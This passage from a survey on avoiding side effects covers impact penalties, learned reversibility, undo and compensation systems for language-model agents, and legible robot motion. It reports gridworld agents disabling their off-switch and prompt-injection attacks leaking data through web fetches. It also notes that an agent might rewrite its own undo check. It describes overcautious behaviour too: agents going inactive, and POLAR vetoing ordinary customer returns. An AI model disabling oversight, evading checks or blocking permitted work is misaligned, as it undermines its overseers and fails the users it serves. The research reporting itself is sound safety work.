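A designer can also adjust the weight while the system runs. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proposes raising λ after each harmful outcome and lowering it after safe ones, so that the long-run rate of harm settles at or below a chosen target. This suits harms that are tolerable occasionally, but offers little protection against a first disaster. As in the cup example, a large enough reward also outweighs any fixed penalty unless the designer limits the reward.

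Language-model agents, which carry out tasks by writing text and using software tools, can also become inactive. *RLVP* (2026) reports experiments in which training with a penalty for rule violations and no reward for the outcome led to zero success in every run. The paper recommends keeping the outcome reward as the main signal and penalising only actions, not omissions.

### When the change is welcome

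Penalising change assumes that the present state of the world is worth keeping. This is often reasonable, since people have arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, but not every change is bad. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a chemical plant. Its reward is the rate of production, minus a penalty for the mass of waste compared with an idle plant. If one reaction released a small amount of poison and another a large amount of oxygen, the penalty would be smaller for the poison. Changing the penalty's weight, β, doesn't help, because the agent shuts the plant down if β is high and may produce toxic waste if it is low. The penalty would also discourage the agent from removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost.

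A penalty that counts only losses of ability leaves the agent free to improve things. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses a stepwise baseline and penalises only negative effects. But in Turner and colleagues' gridworld tests, an agent using a version of AUP that counted only losses disabled its off-switch. Krakovna and colleagues found the same with the inaction baseline, and noted that penalising all change makes it harder for an agent to bring about improvements. With these measures, a designer has to choose between an agent that may make itself harder to switch off and one that avoids useful changes.

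AUP partly solves this, because the designer can choose auxiliary rewards that reflect what matters. A reward that depends on clean water would lead to a large penalty for the poison and none for the oxygen. With a separate reward for each vase, the penalty for the hundredth vase would be as large as for the first, before scaling. But the designer then has to specify what is valuable, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

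*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) measured a similar trade-off in language-model agents that could do favours for others at the expense of an absent team. In requests set up as traps, a penalty on harmful favours reduced the share of favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. The penalty also reduced the share of requests granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. The researchers also tried an automatic check that alerted the agents to errors their changes had caused. The results suggest that this kind of feedback can help agents find safer ways to do a favour without refusing it.

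Lindner and colleagues also propose using the penalty as a signal that the agent should ask its designer before acting. The designer could then approve the oxygen and reject the poison without having listed either in advance. This requires someone who is available and understands the consequences. In an environment where every action appears to have a very large effect, the agent would ask about everything.

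## Learning what can be undone, and tests in larger environments

Relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, which is feasible only in tiny worlds. A 7 by 7 grid in which any square may hold a vase has 2⁴⁹ possible arrangements, more than 500 trillion. The gridworld agents also had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing, which a robot in a house lacks. Some researchers have therefore trained networks to estimate from experience which changes an agent can undo. Others have adapted attainable utility preservation (AUP) to larger worlds. AUP penalises changes in an agent's ability to earn auxiliary rewards.

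### A number that rises when things break

Most people can tell when a film of a breaking vase is running backwards, but a film of someone pacing up and down looks much the same in both directions. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, use this difference to detect irreversible changes. They train a neural network h that gives each state a number, in such a way that the number tends to rise as time passes. In one version, training maximises

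E[Δh] − λ × E[(Δh)²], where Δh = h(sₜ₊₁) − h(sₜ)

and the averages run over all the steps in the recorded experience. The first term favours numbers that rise. The second penalises every change in h and stops it from growing without limit.

Suppose the data contain moves between two states, A and B. A fraction p of these moves go from A to B and the rest go back. If d is h(B) − h(A), the quantity to maximise is (2p − 1)d − λd², which is largest at

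d = (2p − 1) / 2λ.

With λ = 0.5, h rises by 2p − 1. A vase only goes from whole to broken, so p is 1 and h rises by 1. An agent steps left about as often as right, so p is 0.5 and h stays level. If a change happens three times as often as its reverse, p is 0.75 and h rises by 0.5.

The agent then receives its ordinary reward minus β × max(Δh, 0). Computing this penalty takes one network and two states, with no table of pairs or model of inaction.

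Rahaman and colleagues tried the method on a 7 by 7 grid with vases on about half the squares. A vase disappears when the agent enters its square. They trained h on 4,096 episodes of random movement, each 128 steps long. The value of h jumped whenever the agent broke a vase and otherwise stayed level. The jumps were all about the same height, so each further vase adds about as much to the penalty as the first. By contrast, relative reachability with equal weights on all states adds almost no penalty for vases broken after the first ten.

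In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, h rose sharply when the agent pushed a box against a wall. In a grid of tomato plants that dry out unless the agent waters them, h rose as the plants dried and fell when the agent watered one. The size of the decrease closely matched the moisture the plant gained. In a simulation of a car in a valley, h was highest where friction brings the car to rest. Without friction, the car can roll back and forth forever, and h carried almost no information.

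The group also used h as a safety penalty in the vase grid. The agent gained 1 for each step towards a goal and lost 1 for each step away from it. It also lost 0.1 for every step, 10 for running out of time, and 4 whenever h increased by more than a set threshold. Walking around a vase takes two extra steps, so the agent loses 0.2, much less than it loses for breaking the vase. The agent broke fewer vases than one without the penalty, but it also reached the goal less often. Rahaman and colleagues did not ensure that the agent could reach every goal without breaking a vase, so some of these failures may come from layouts where vases blocked every path.

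Without a baseline state, the penalty applies to any irreversible event, including those the agent did not cause. In the sushi restaurant from the previous section, h would rise when the customer ate the sushi. This could give the agent the same reason to take the sushi away as a starting-state baseline does.

### Which observation came first

Grinsztajn and colleagues turned a similar idea into a sorting task in *There Is No Turning Back* (2021). Their network receives two observations from the same episode and estimates which came first. If ψ(x, y) is its estimated probability that x preceded y, the loss for each pair is

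−log ψ(x, y) if x came first, and −log(1 − ψ(x, y)) if y did.

The recording provides the correct answers, so no one has to label the data. To judge an action that leads from state s to state s′, the method uses ψ(s′, s), the estimated probability that s′ came before s. If no route leads from s′ back to s, then s′ never precedes s in any episode, and a well-trained network gives a probability near zero. If the agent moves freely between the two states, both orders are about equally common and the probability is near one half.

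If s′ sometimes precedes s, a route back to s must exist, but if it never does, a route may still exist that the agent hasn't taken.

Grinsztajn and colleagues use the estimate in two ways. In exploration, the agent receives a penalty for actions that look irreversible. In control, the agent discards any action whose estimate falls below a threshold and chooses another.

They tested the method in three environments. In Cartpole, a cart has to keep a pole balanced, and a fallen pole does not come back up. An agent that avoided irreversible changes learned to keep the pole upright without receiving the task's reward. In Turf, walking on grass ruins it, and the agent learned to take the stone path to its goal. In Sokoban, the penalty helped an agent learn to solve puzzles, because many irreversible pushes make a puzzle impossible to finish. But some irreversible pushes are part of the solution,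 so a soft penalty suits Sokoban better than a veto.

### Where time order misleads

A door shows how the inference can fail. Suppose an agent opens a closed door whenever it finds one. It then either closes the door again, with probability q, or leaves and ends the episode. If we record one observation each time the door changes state, starting with the closed door, and compare every closed-door observation with every open-door one from the same episode, the open door comes first in a fraction

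q / (1 + q)

of the pairs. For an agent that nearly always closes the door, this is close to one half. For one that closes it 2% of the time, it is about 2%, although closing the door takes a single move. A network trained on the second agent's data would treat opening a door as almost irreversible. Grinsztajn and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate depends on the policy that produced the data.

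The opposite error is also possible. Rahaman and colleagues give the example of kintsugi, the Japanese craft of repairing broken pottery. In recordings of someone practising it, vases go from broken to whole. A network trained on these recordings would give whole vases the higher number, so the penalty would apply to mending a vase, not breaking one.

Their remedy is to collect the data with random actions, since an agent that acts at random is very unlikely to repair a broken vase. But random actions seldom take an agent far into a complicated environment, so it learns little about the changes possible there. Random actions also break vases. This does no harm in a simulator, but a robot in a real house would cause real damage unless it could learn from recordings of other people's accidents.

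Anything in the data that changes steadily can also mislead the network. When Rahaman and colleagues added a clock to the network's input, h partly followed the clock and rose at every step, though breaking a vase still mostly stood out. Adding random noise did much less harm, because noise has no direction in time. A robot's camera would record many natural clocks, such as fading daylight.

Later work has tried to make the estimate more reliable. *Learning to Undo* (2025) argues that Grinsztajn and colleagues' method judges reversibility within a fixed window of time, so it can miss long routes back, and that designers have to retune its single threshold for each environment. It proposes keeping a running estimate from the agent's own experience, over a number of steps that the designer can change without retraining a classifier. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) instead trains a classifier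 on some states already labeled as reversible or irreversible. In its experiments, agents needed significantly fewer human interventions than with earlier methods that used no labels. A modest amount of human knowledge may therefore help more here than a better way of inferring reversibility from time order.

### SafeLife

Most of these environments contain one kind of damage, which a designer can foresee. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a harder test built from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of living and dead cells that change according to fixed rules. A dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three living neighbours, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three.

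Even these rules make it hard to predict what an agent can safely touch. Four living cells in a square are stable because each has three living neighbours. If the agent removes one and walks away, the gap has three living neighbours, so the square repairs itself. If it removes two, the remaining cells have one neighbour each and die.

In SafeLife an agent moves around such a grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. It earns three points for each new cell in a marked area, one for each red cell it removes, and one for reaching the exit. Green cells earn it nothing, and they form fragile patterns that often block its path. The test is whether the agent leaves these patterns alone without being told to. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train agents on some and test them on others.

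To score side effects, the program compares the green cells with those in a copy of the level where the agent did nothing. It runs both versions for another 1,000 steps and averages the cells, which captures delayed damage and reduces the effect of chance. The score is the smallest total penalty for rearranging one average pattern into the other. Moving a cell one square adds about 0.2, moving it five adds about 0.76, and creating or destroying a cell adds 1. Wainwright and Eckersley insist that designers use this score only for testing, because an agent trained on it would learn to protect green cells in particular.

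Agents trained without any penalty became skilled but not safe. Their side effects fell by 30% to 50% early in training, when they stopped acting clumsily, but didn't fall further as their skill improved. The researchers then tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state, which worked to some extent in levels without spawners. On the creation task, a moderate penalty cut damage to green cells from 35% to 21% of the possible maximum, while the share of the task completed fell from 48% to 42%. Doubling the penalty cut damage to 13% and completion to 27%.

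With spawners, the penalty caused the same interference that Krakovna and colleagues had found in the sushi grid. On the removal task, a small penalty reduced damage to green cells only from 28% to 23%, but it raised disruption of the yellow patterns from 9%, which is no more than chance variation, to 91%. The agent was destroying new yellow cells to return the level to its starting state. Its average episode grew from 131 steps to 988, near the limit of 1,000. On a task that consisted only of reaching the exit, an even smaller penalty reduced the success rate from 64% to 6.7% and did not protect the green cells.

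Wainwright and Eckersley point out that reachability-based methods have particular difficulty in levels with spawners, because an agent rarely sees the same state twice.

### A single auxiliary reward

AUP used random auxiliary rewards in the gridworlds, but these are impractical in a SafeLife level, which has billions of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) replaces them with a single auxiliary reward that a network generates on its own.

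The agent begins with 100,000 random steps and records what it sees. The researchers then train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses each view and the other reconstructs it. The compressed version is a single number, which serves as the auxiliary reward. It depends on the patterns in view, but nobody chose what it measures. Over the next million steps, another network learns how much of this reward the agent could earn after each possible action. The researchers freeze that network and train the agent on its real task for 3.9 million steps, using the frozen estimates to compute the AUP penalty, without the scaling used in the gridworlds. The penalty's weight λ rises gradually from 0.001 to 0.1, so the agent learns the task before the penalty becomes severe. Each run took eight hours of computing, compared with six for ordinary training.

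A short proof in the same paper connects this penalty to reversibility. If an agent can get from either of two states to the other within k steps, and every reward lies between 0 and 1, then the most it can earn from them differs by at most

(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ).

With SafeLife's γ of 0.97, the difference is at most 1.97 for two states that are two steps apart, but it can approach 33 for states with no route between them. Actions that are easy to undo therefore always receive a small penalty, but the proof does not show that irreversible actions receive a large one. With a single auxiliary reward, the agent receives no penalty for destroying things that have no effect on that reward.

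Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli compared AUP on four tasks with two versions of the same learning algorithm, one with no penalty and one with the penalty for every change from the starting state.

| Task | Reward with AUP, compared with no penalty | Side effects with AUP, as a share of those with no penalty | Starting-state penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns | higher | 28% | few side effects, less reward than AUP |
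| Create patterns among more green cells | lower | 63% | fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Create patterns near a spawner | 111% | 39% | usually no reward |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% | far fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |

The simple penalty did well on side effects in the three tasks without a spawner because nothing in those levels changes much unless the agent changes it. Penalising every change there is nearly the same as penalising the hidden score. AUP did well on the spawner task, which is the better test of it.

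It is surprising that a penalty could raise the task reward. It cannot do so for an agent that already acts perfectly, but these agents were still learning, and Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty might have usefully guided their learning. They do not know why, which makes the result harder to interpret, because AUP might owe some of its success to faster learning rather than to caution.

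Other results were also unexpected. More auxiliary rewards had reduced side effects in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife four or eight gave worse results than one. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with a random formula for turning the view into a number, side effects fell by 48% in the spawner task and only slightly in the others. With the penalty strength λ set to 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving entirely.

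The size of the benefit is uncertain. In the main comparison, AUP reduced side effects on the easiest creation task to 28% of what they were without a penalty. In a second set of experiments with the same task and settings, it reduced them only to just over half. The researchers report that results depended on which levels the program happened to generate. They trained and tested each agent on the same eight levels. In a separate experiment, where every episode used a new level, side effects were generally higher. AUP could still reduce them substantially without losing reward, but only with a more detailed compression of the agent's view.

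Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), summarises this work as showing that AUP scales to complex environments without giving up task performance. This is somewhat too strong, because AUP earned less than the unpenalised agent on one of the four tasks. Turner is more cautious about dangerous systems, writing that he has no method that reliably prevents an AI agent from seeking power, and he presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact.

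### Reusing caution, and later work

An agent trained with AUP has to learn caution again for each task. Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, separate caution from the task. They train one agent only to avoid side effects and a second agent on the task. The second agent's loss includes an extra term:

loss = task loss + β × (distance between the two agents' action probabilities).

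The cautious agent provides a soft bias over actions that designers can reuse. Miret and colleagues trained it on one SafeLife task in levels without spawners, then applied it unchanged to other tasks, including some in levels that change on their own. On 100 levels not used in training, the resulting agents did about as well on both reward and side effects as agents trained with a penalty for each task. This suggests that some caution transfers between tasks that share the same rules. But the cautious agent learned from a measure of side effects that SafeLife supplied, so a designer would still need such a measure in a new environment. Miret and colleagues also used their own judgement of the best results to choose which penalty strengths to report, and they did not compare their method with AUP.

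Research on reversibility has continued, partly on robots that must learn without a person resetting their surroundings after each attempt. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for this problem, includes reversibility as one of its dimensions. The 2026 experiments on language-model agents described in the previous section penalised rule violations and harmful favours, so they do not test whether AUP or relative reachability would work at that scale.

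Turner and colleagues name several obstacles to larger applications of AUP. Some environments offer no action that counts as doing nothing. Learning the auxiliary values separately can take a lot of computation. They had not tested AUP on agents that see only part of their situation, as robots and software agents normally do. An agent may also cause distant damage that doesn't change its estimate of what it can still achieve, and the penalty would then be close to zero however serious the damage was.

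## Building in repair: reset, undo and compensation

A penalty for irreversible change gives an agent a reason to avoid causing damage, but it doesn't teach the agent to repair damage. Suppose a robot spills coffee on a tiled floor. Relative reachability is calculated for the best possible policy, which could mop the floor, so the clean floor still counts as reachable. But if this robot has never learned to mop, it will leave the coffee there. A bias towards repair depends instead on what the agent itself can do. The agent prefers states from which it already knows how to return, and it practises returning during training.

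### Learning the way back

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained a forward policy, rewarded for doing the task, together with a reset policy, rewarded for returning the environment to a starting state. The two policies take turns, so the agent practises undoing the task as well as doing it.

The reset policy also decides which actions the forward policy may take. Let Q_reset(s, a) be the total discounted reward that the reset policy can expect if the agent takes action a in state s. The agent takes the action only if

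Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min.

If Q_reset falls below Q_min, the reset policy takes over at once. If a successful reset earns 1 and anything else earns 0, Q_reset is roughly the probability that the reset will succeed. A Q_min of 0.4 then blocks any action that leaves the agent with less than a 40% chance of getting back. This veto is learned, and it permits more actions as the reset policy improves. If the reset policy fails several times in a row, a person has to restore the environment (a "hard reset").

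In a small grid with squares that the agent could enter but never leave, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 reduced hard resets by 78% and barely changed the number of steps needed to learn the task. In a simulated task where an arm pushes a puck and can knock it out of reach, the agent learned more slowly than with ordinary training but reached the same reward with half as many hard resets. A simulated cheetah learning to run along a clifftop needed about a tenth as many hard resets as with ordinary training, and its final reward was substantially higher. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the ordinary agent wasted much of its training stuck in places it could not leave.

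The veto depends on accurate estimates of Q_reset, but these are least accurate in unfamiliar states. The researchers therefore used 20 networks to estimate it, each starting from different random weights. With a single network, the agent failed to learn the puck task and still needed many hard resets.

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state or a similar one. They count every hard reset as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. They ran all their experiments in simulation, where a program can check directly whether a reset has worked. A real robot would have to judge this from noisy sensors. They also assume that the agent can complete the task in a way it can undo, which excludes tasks such as making an omelette.

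Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, drop the requirement to return to the start. Their recovery policy only has to bring the agent back to a safe state nearby. Certain states count as violations, such as touching a wall, and a network called the safety critic estimates the discounted probability of reaching one:

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ_risk × E[Q_risk(s′, a′)].

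Here c is 1 if s is a violation and 0 otherwise, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. At each step the task policy proposes an action. If the action's Q_risk is above a threshold ε, the recovery policy acts instead. With γ_risk at 0.8 and ε at 0.3, a collision certain to happen in six steps gives a Q_risk of 0.26, so the task policy stays in control. At five steps the value is 0.33 and the recovery policy takes over.

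The critic and the recovery policy are first trained on recordings of violations. This still requires accidents, but people can cause them under supervision before the agent acts on its own, for instance by steering it into the nearest obstacle. For a simulated robot arm that had to lift one block without toppling others, 1,000 recorded steps were enough.

The task policy also has to learn what happens when it proposes a dangerous action. The algorithm therefore records each outcome as if the task policy's proposed action had caused it, even when the recovery policy acted instead. Without this relabelling, the task policy kept proposing unsafe actions and the agent rarely completed the task.

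Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by successes per violation. In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method. They also tested it on a physical surgical robot, which had to move its tip to within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles. Recovery RL scored about three times higher there, though with only three runs per method. In most tasks, when a violation occurred, the recovery policy was already in control. The critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy couldn't get the agent out of it. The researchers suggest that the agent could then call a human supervisor, which would be a form of deferral.

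Recovery RL acts before damage occurs and does not repair it afterwards. Repair is easier in software, where a program can save a copy of almost anything before changing it.

### A file edit, a refund and a sent message

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, such as a command that writes a file or sends an email. Suppose the agent spoils a file, charges a customer twice and sends a message to the wrong person. If the agent saved the old version of the file, it can restore that version exactly. Refunding the second charge is compensation, because the customer gets the money back but the bank statement still shows both transactions, and the customer may have been short of money for a week. Sending the message is irreversible, because deleting it doesn't make the recipient forget it.

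Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use similar categories to study what happens when users change their minds while an agent is working. They conclude that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, since an action with no inverse and no acceptable compensation permanently conflicts with a request that needs it undone. The result is still useful to designers. Because better planning can't recover an email that someone has already received, they can add a cancellation command or move the irreversible steps to the end of the task.

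When an agent receives a new request partway through a task, one algorithm finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the request, goes back to just before it and keeps all the work up to that point. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3 on simulated tasks, the results were about as good as those from starting over, and the agent discarded about a fifteenth as many completed steps.

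Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. This is reasonable if the email gave the wrong time for a meeting, but not if it contained a patient's test results. So whether an agent can compensate for an action may depend on what it sent as well as which tool it used.

The undo systems and checks described below operate outside the model rather than as biases inside it. They save earlier states, score proposed tool calls or hold them for approval, and they leave the model's weights unchanged. A model prone to deleting files remains just as prone to it behind an undo system, and will delete them wherever a call bypasses that system. A designer can read the rules, correct them and use them with a different model, all without retraining. But the rules protect only against calls that pass through them, and somebody has to describe every tool.

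### Undoing what an agent has done

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) observes that people find it hard to check an agent's code before it runs and often much easier to judge the result. The GoEX system therefore lets the agent act and gives the user a way to undo the action. For files and databases, it can keep earlier versions. An email service may not offer an undo command, so the system can save a copy of an email before deleting it. Saving every intermediate state would use a lot of resources, so GoEX can group actions and save the state only between groups.

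Some actions cannot be undone. Patil and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant to email their boss, and the assistant sends a sensitive email to the wrong person. For such cases, they propose limiting the possible damage in advance, for example by letting the agent read email but not send it. They compare this to a user who would risk a pizza going to the wrong address but would not give the agent access to a bank account.

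Longer tasks need a plan for undoing several dependent steps. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, adapt a method that database researchers introduced in 1987. The system pairs each step Tᵢ with a compensating step Cᵢ. If step Tⱼ fails, it runs

Cⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₂, …, C₁.

If an agent has booked a hotel and then a train, and the flight booking fails, SagaLLM cancels the train first and then the hotel, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. It also keeps a graph of these dependencies outside the model's conversation, since a language model can lose track of an early booking in a long exchange. Chang and Geng report better consistency than with language models working alone, particularly when plans had to change. Compensation restores the original state only in the respects the designer chose to track, though they describe it as a return to that state; the hotel may keep a cancellation fee,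 for example.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes STRATUS, a system that repairs faults in cloud computing services. STRATUS saves a checkpoint before each limited set of changes and records its actions. It then measures the fault's severity to decide whether to keep the changes or have an undo agent reverse them. This suits a service whose health a program can measure, but few tasks have such a clear measure. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey that discusses STRATUS, notes that the evidence for rollback and related practices comes mainly from software repositories and test environments.

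### Looking for a way back before acting

POLAR, the system that Kang and colleagues built, looks for a way back before the agent acts. A person first writes a list of how each tool's effects can be reversed, under what conditions and at what loss. When the agent proposes a change, POLAR searches the list for a sequence of undo steps. An exact inverse scores w, the confidence of the person who wrote the entry, and a compensating step scores

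w × (1 − loss).

An action with an uncontrollable outside effect scores 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR vetoes the action if that score is below 0.80. With a w of 0.9, a cancellation with a loss of 0.1 scores 0.81 and passes, but a loss of 0.2 lowers the score to 0.72, which leads to a veto.

The group tested POLAR with six language models on a benchmark that simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The score was the average reward for handling a task correctly, between 0 and 1. POLAR raised the score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on the airline tasks, but the two strongest models got worse. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, fell from 0.46 to 0.21 on the shop tasks. POLAR had blocked 150 of its attempts to return delivered goods, although returning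 goods is an ordinary customer request.

The gains on the airline tasks may have little to do with whether changes can be undone. In one test with the smallest Qwen model, Kang and colleagues removed everything from the list except exact inverses. The airline list contained none, so POLAR blocked nearly every change. The reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full list. Weak agents may make so many wrong changes that blocking most of them helps. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown POLAR to be better than blanket refusal. They also did not label which blocked actions were harmful or run the undo steps to see whether they worked.

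*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests whether changes can be undone when agents modify their own prompts, tools and settings. Suppose an agent changes a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds. To undo this, a program must have saved the 30. If there was no time limit before, it must delete the setting. *EvoUndo* therefore requires two small programs with every change, one that records what matters beforehand and one that restores it. It tests them from many different starting states, because an undo that works in one state may fail in another.

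A language model proposed changes for 600 tasks. Of these changes, 478 achieved their purpose, but 197 of those failed the recovery test. The model then had up to four attempts to repair the undo programs, with feedback on the errors. When it could use only commands for restoring settings, prompts, tools and routing, it repaired none of the 197. With additional commands for files, network connections and the order of components, it repaired 180. Even a separate search with access to information withheld from the model had found solutions for only 48 of the 197 using the original commands. Most of the failures therefore seem to come from the limited set of undo commands, not from the feedback. Utgoff and Mitchell had described the same kind of limit for programs that learn concepts.

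The simpler method of saving and restoring just the affected part of the set-up did better than EvoUndo where it was available. In a test of undoing one change after a different part had changed, it worked in all 300 tasks, compared with 243 for EvoUndo. When the same part had changed again, it worked in 159 tasks and EvoUndo in 131. Sah and colleagues intend EvoUndo for cases where a direct copy is unavailable or insufficient, but they have not shown an advantage there. Their tests also leave out outside services. An agent that can rewrite its own set-up might also be able to rewrite the check.

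### Reversibility Classes

POLAR and SagaLLM need someone to work out how to reverse each tool's effects, so every new tool adds to this work. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes a shared vocabulary for it, called Reversibility Classes, and applies the vocabulary to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to tools.

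| Class | What recovery requires | Tools | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | 333 | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved state | 31 | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | 18 | Ask, or use an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Not possible | 115 | Never act without authorisation |

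An action belongs in R1 only if there is a complete record of the earlier state, the agent can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A log of what happened is not enough on its own. An action's class can depend on the details of the call. A tool missing from the registry counts as R4 unless a trusted source has described it. By default, the system asks for approval for any action in R2 or above.

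Developers can already label MCP tools, for example as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into classes and compared them with the registry's classes for 481 tools. The classes differed for 118 tools, with the developers' labels giving a higher class for 85 and a lower one for 33. Some of the difference arises because the conversion cannot express compensation. An agent relying on the developers' labels would have used 20 tools without the approval that the registry requires, and asked for approval to use 41 for which the registry requires none.

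These differences do not show which labels are right. The researchers drafted the registry with AI assistance. Sufi, one of the two authors, reviewed 150 tools and rated 148 of them, 139 by approving AI-proposed ratings in batches. Only 75 ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six were lower. The paper states that nobody independent has rated the tools. The disagreements were partly about where the effects of an action end, such as whether a notification that someone might read counts as disclosure.

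The researchers also tested the classes on 2,158 recorded runs of an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some runs contained attacks, in which the agent read text with hidden instructions. The researchers could identify the action responsible for 29 successful attacks. Their system would have required approval for all 29, while a simple rule that separates reading from writing would have caught 18. Across 1,209 runs without attacks, their system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simple rule.

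All 11 of the extra attacks depended on how the system treats fetching a web page. A fetch sends the site an address, which can contain private data, so the system requires approval for a fetch from an unapproved site once the agent has read any data in the session. When the researchers treated fetching as ordinary reading, the count fell back to 18. This is good evidence that a read-only tool can leak information, but weak evidence for the classes as a whole. A recording also can't show what the agent or the user would have done after a request for approval.

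Direct tests exposed errors in the draft. The registry assigns class R1 to saving a version in Git, a program that keeps a history of files. The documented undo worked in ordinary cases, but if the user was in the middle of combining two versions, it lost the record of that operation. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three lost text in a richer editor. A single class for each tool can't capture such differences.

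### What undo misses

Disclosing information is the clearest example of an action that cannot be undone. A system can restore every file on the agent's side, but the recipient will still have the information. Patil and colleagues suggest letting an agent read but not send. This helps, but the web-page attacks show that permission to read can be enough to leak information.

Undoing an action can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file, and then someone else edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved file removed both edits in all four versions of the test. A merge, which compares the saved file, the agent's version and the current one, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. They found the same problem in a database. If an agent creates a table and a colleague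 adds a row, deleting the table returns the database to its earlier state but also deletes the colleague's row. A test that only compares the database with its earlier state would count this as a perfect recovery. A penalty that uses the starting state as its baseline has the same defect. The risk grows the longer the error goes unnoticed, because more work may depend on it by then.

Harm can also build up from steps that are each easy to reverse. Suppose an agent that screens job applications wrongly rejects older applicants. The employer could reverse any one rejection the same day, so each would pass a check on reversibility. But a month later, the posts are filled and the applicants have taken other jobs. POLAR's scoring has a related weakness, because a sequence gets the score of its weakest step however long it is. If each of ten undo steps had an independent 90% chance of working,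 all ten would work only about 35% of the time. Waghmare and Sufi's rule for web pages takes earlier actions in a session into account, but only to catch data leaks.

For many of these problems, designers have the system ask a person for approval, but people who get too many requests may start approving them without reading. The recorded runs had 1,904 requests, or about 1.6 per run. The agent succeeded in 770 runs without an attack, and 651 of those would have included at least one request. Saving copies of files beforehand would have removed just one request, because the agent rarely made changes that a saved copy could undo. Asking only about high-severity actions would have cut the requests to 1,087, but it would have caught only nine of the 29 attacks. Waghmare and Sufi did not measure how often people would have refused the right requests.

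## Building in predictable behaviour

People can approve or correct an agent's actions more reliably if the agent behaves as they expect. "Predictable" can mean that an observer can forecast a system's next action, that a user can forecast which tasks it will get right, or that people can rely on its behaviour not to change abruptly in unfamiliar conditions. A system can have one of these properties without the others. A club player can't forecast a strong chess program's moves but can confidently forecast that it will win. A welding robot's movements are easy to forecast, but it may keep making them when the part is missing.

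### Expected motion and legible motion

Someone who works beside a robot needs to predict its movements and work out what it is trying to do. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) showed that these two needs can conflict. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly and confidently infer it from the movement. A longer account, *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014), compares this difference to handwriting, where people try to write clearly for others but fall back on habit in a diary.

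Their model assumes that the observer expects the robot to be efficient. If C[ξ] is the cost of a path ξ, such as its length, the path's predictability is

exp(−C[ξ]).

For legibility, the observer applies Bayes' rule to the part of the path seen so far. If all goals are equally likely beforehand and we count only the cheapest path to each, the probability of a goal G once the hand has moved from S to Q is proportional to

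exp(C*(S, G) − C*(Q, G)),

where C* is the cost of the cheapest path between two points. The observer therefore favours the goal that the hand has come closest to reaching, relative to where it started.

Suppose two cups stand 20 cm apart, 40 cm in front of a robot's hand, and each 5 cm of movement adds a penalty of 1. If the hand heads straight for the right-hand cup, the observer gives that cup a probability of 58% when the hand is 10 cm forward. If the hand first swings out to the right, so that it is directly in front of the cup when it is 10 cm forward, the probability is 77%. The second path is 3 cm longer, so its predictability score is 44% lower.

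A robot can also exaggerate its movements too much. In *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), the robot makes its path as legible as possible within a limit on how unpredictable it may be. Studies with people new to robots found that legibility rose significantly within this limit. Beyond it, the movement confused people, and they were less confident that they knew the robot's intent. Setting the limit requires a cost function that matches what observers expect, and Dragan and Srinivasa call finding one for each observer a key challenge.

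### Entropy as a measure of unpredictability

Entropy measures unpredictability without a model of what a person expects. If an agent's possible next steps have probabilities pᵢ, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

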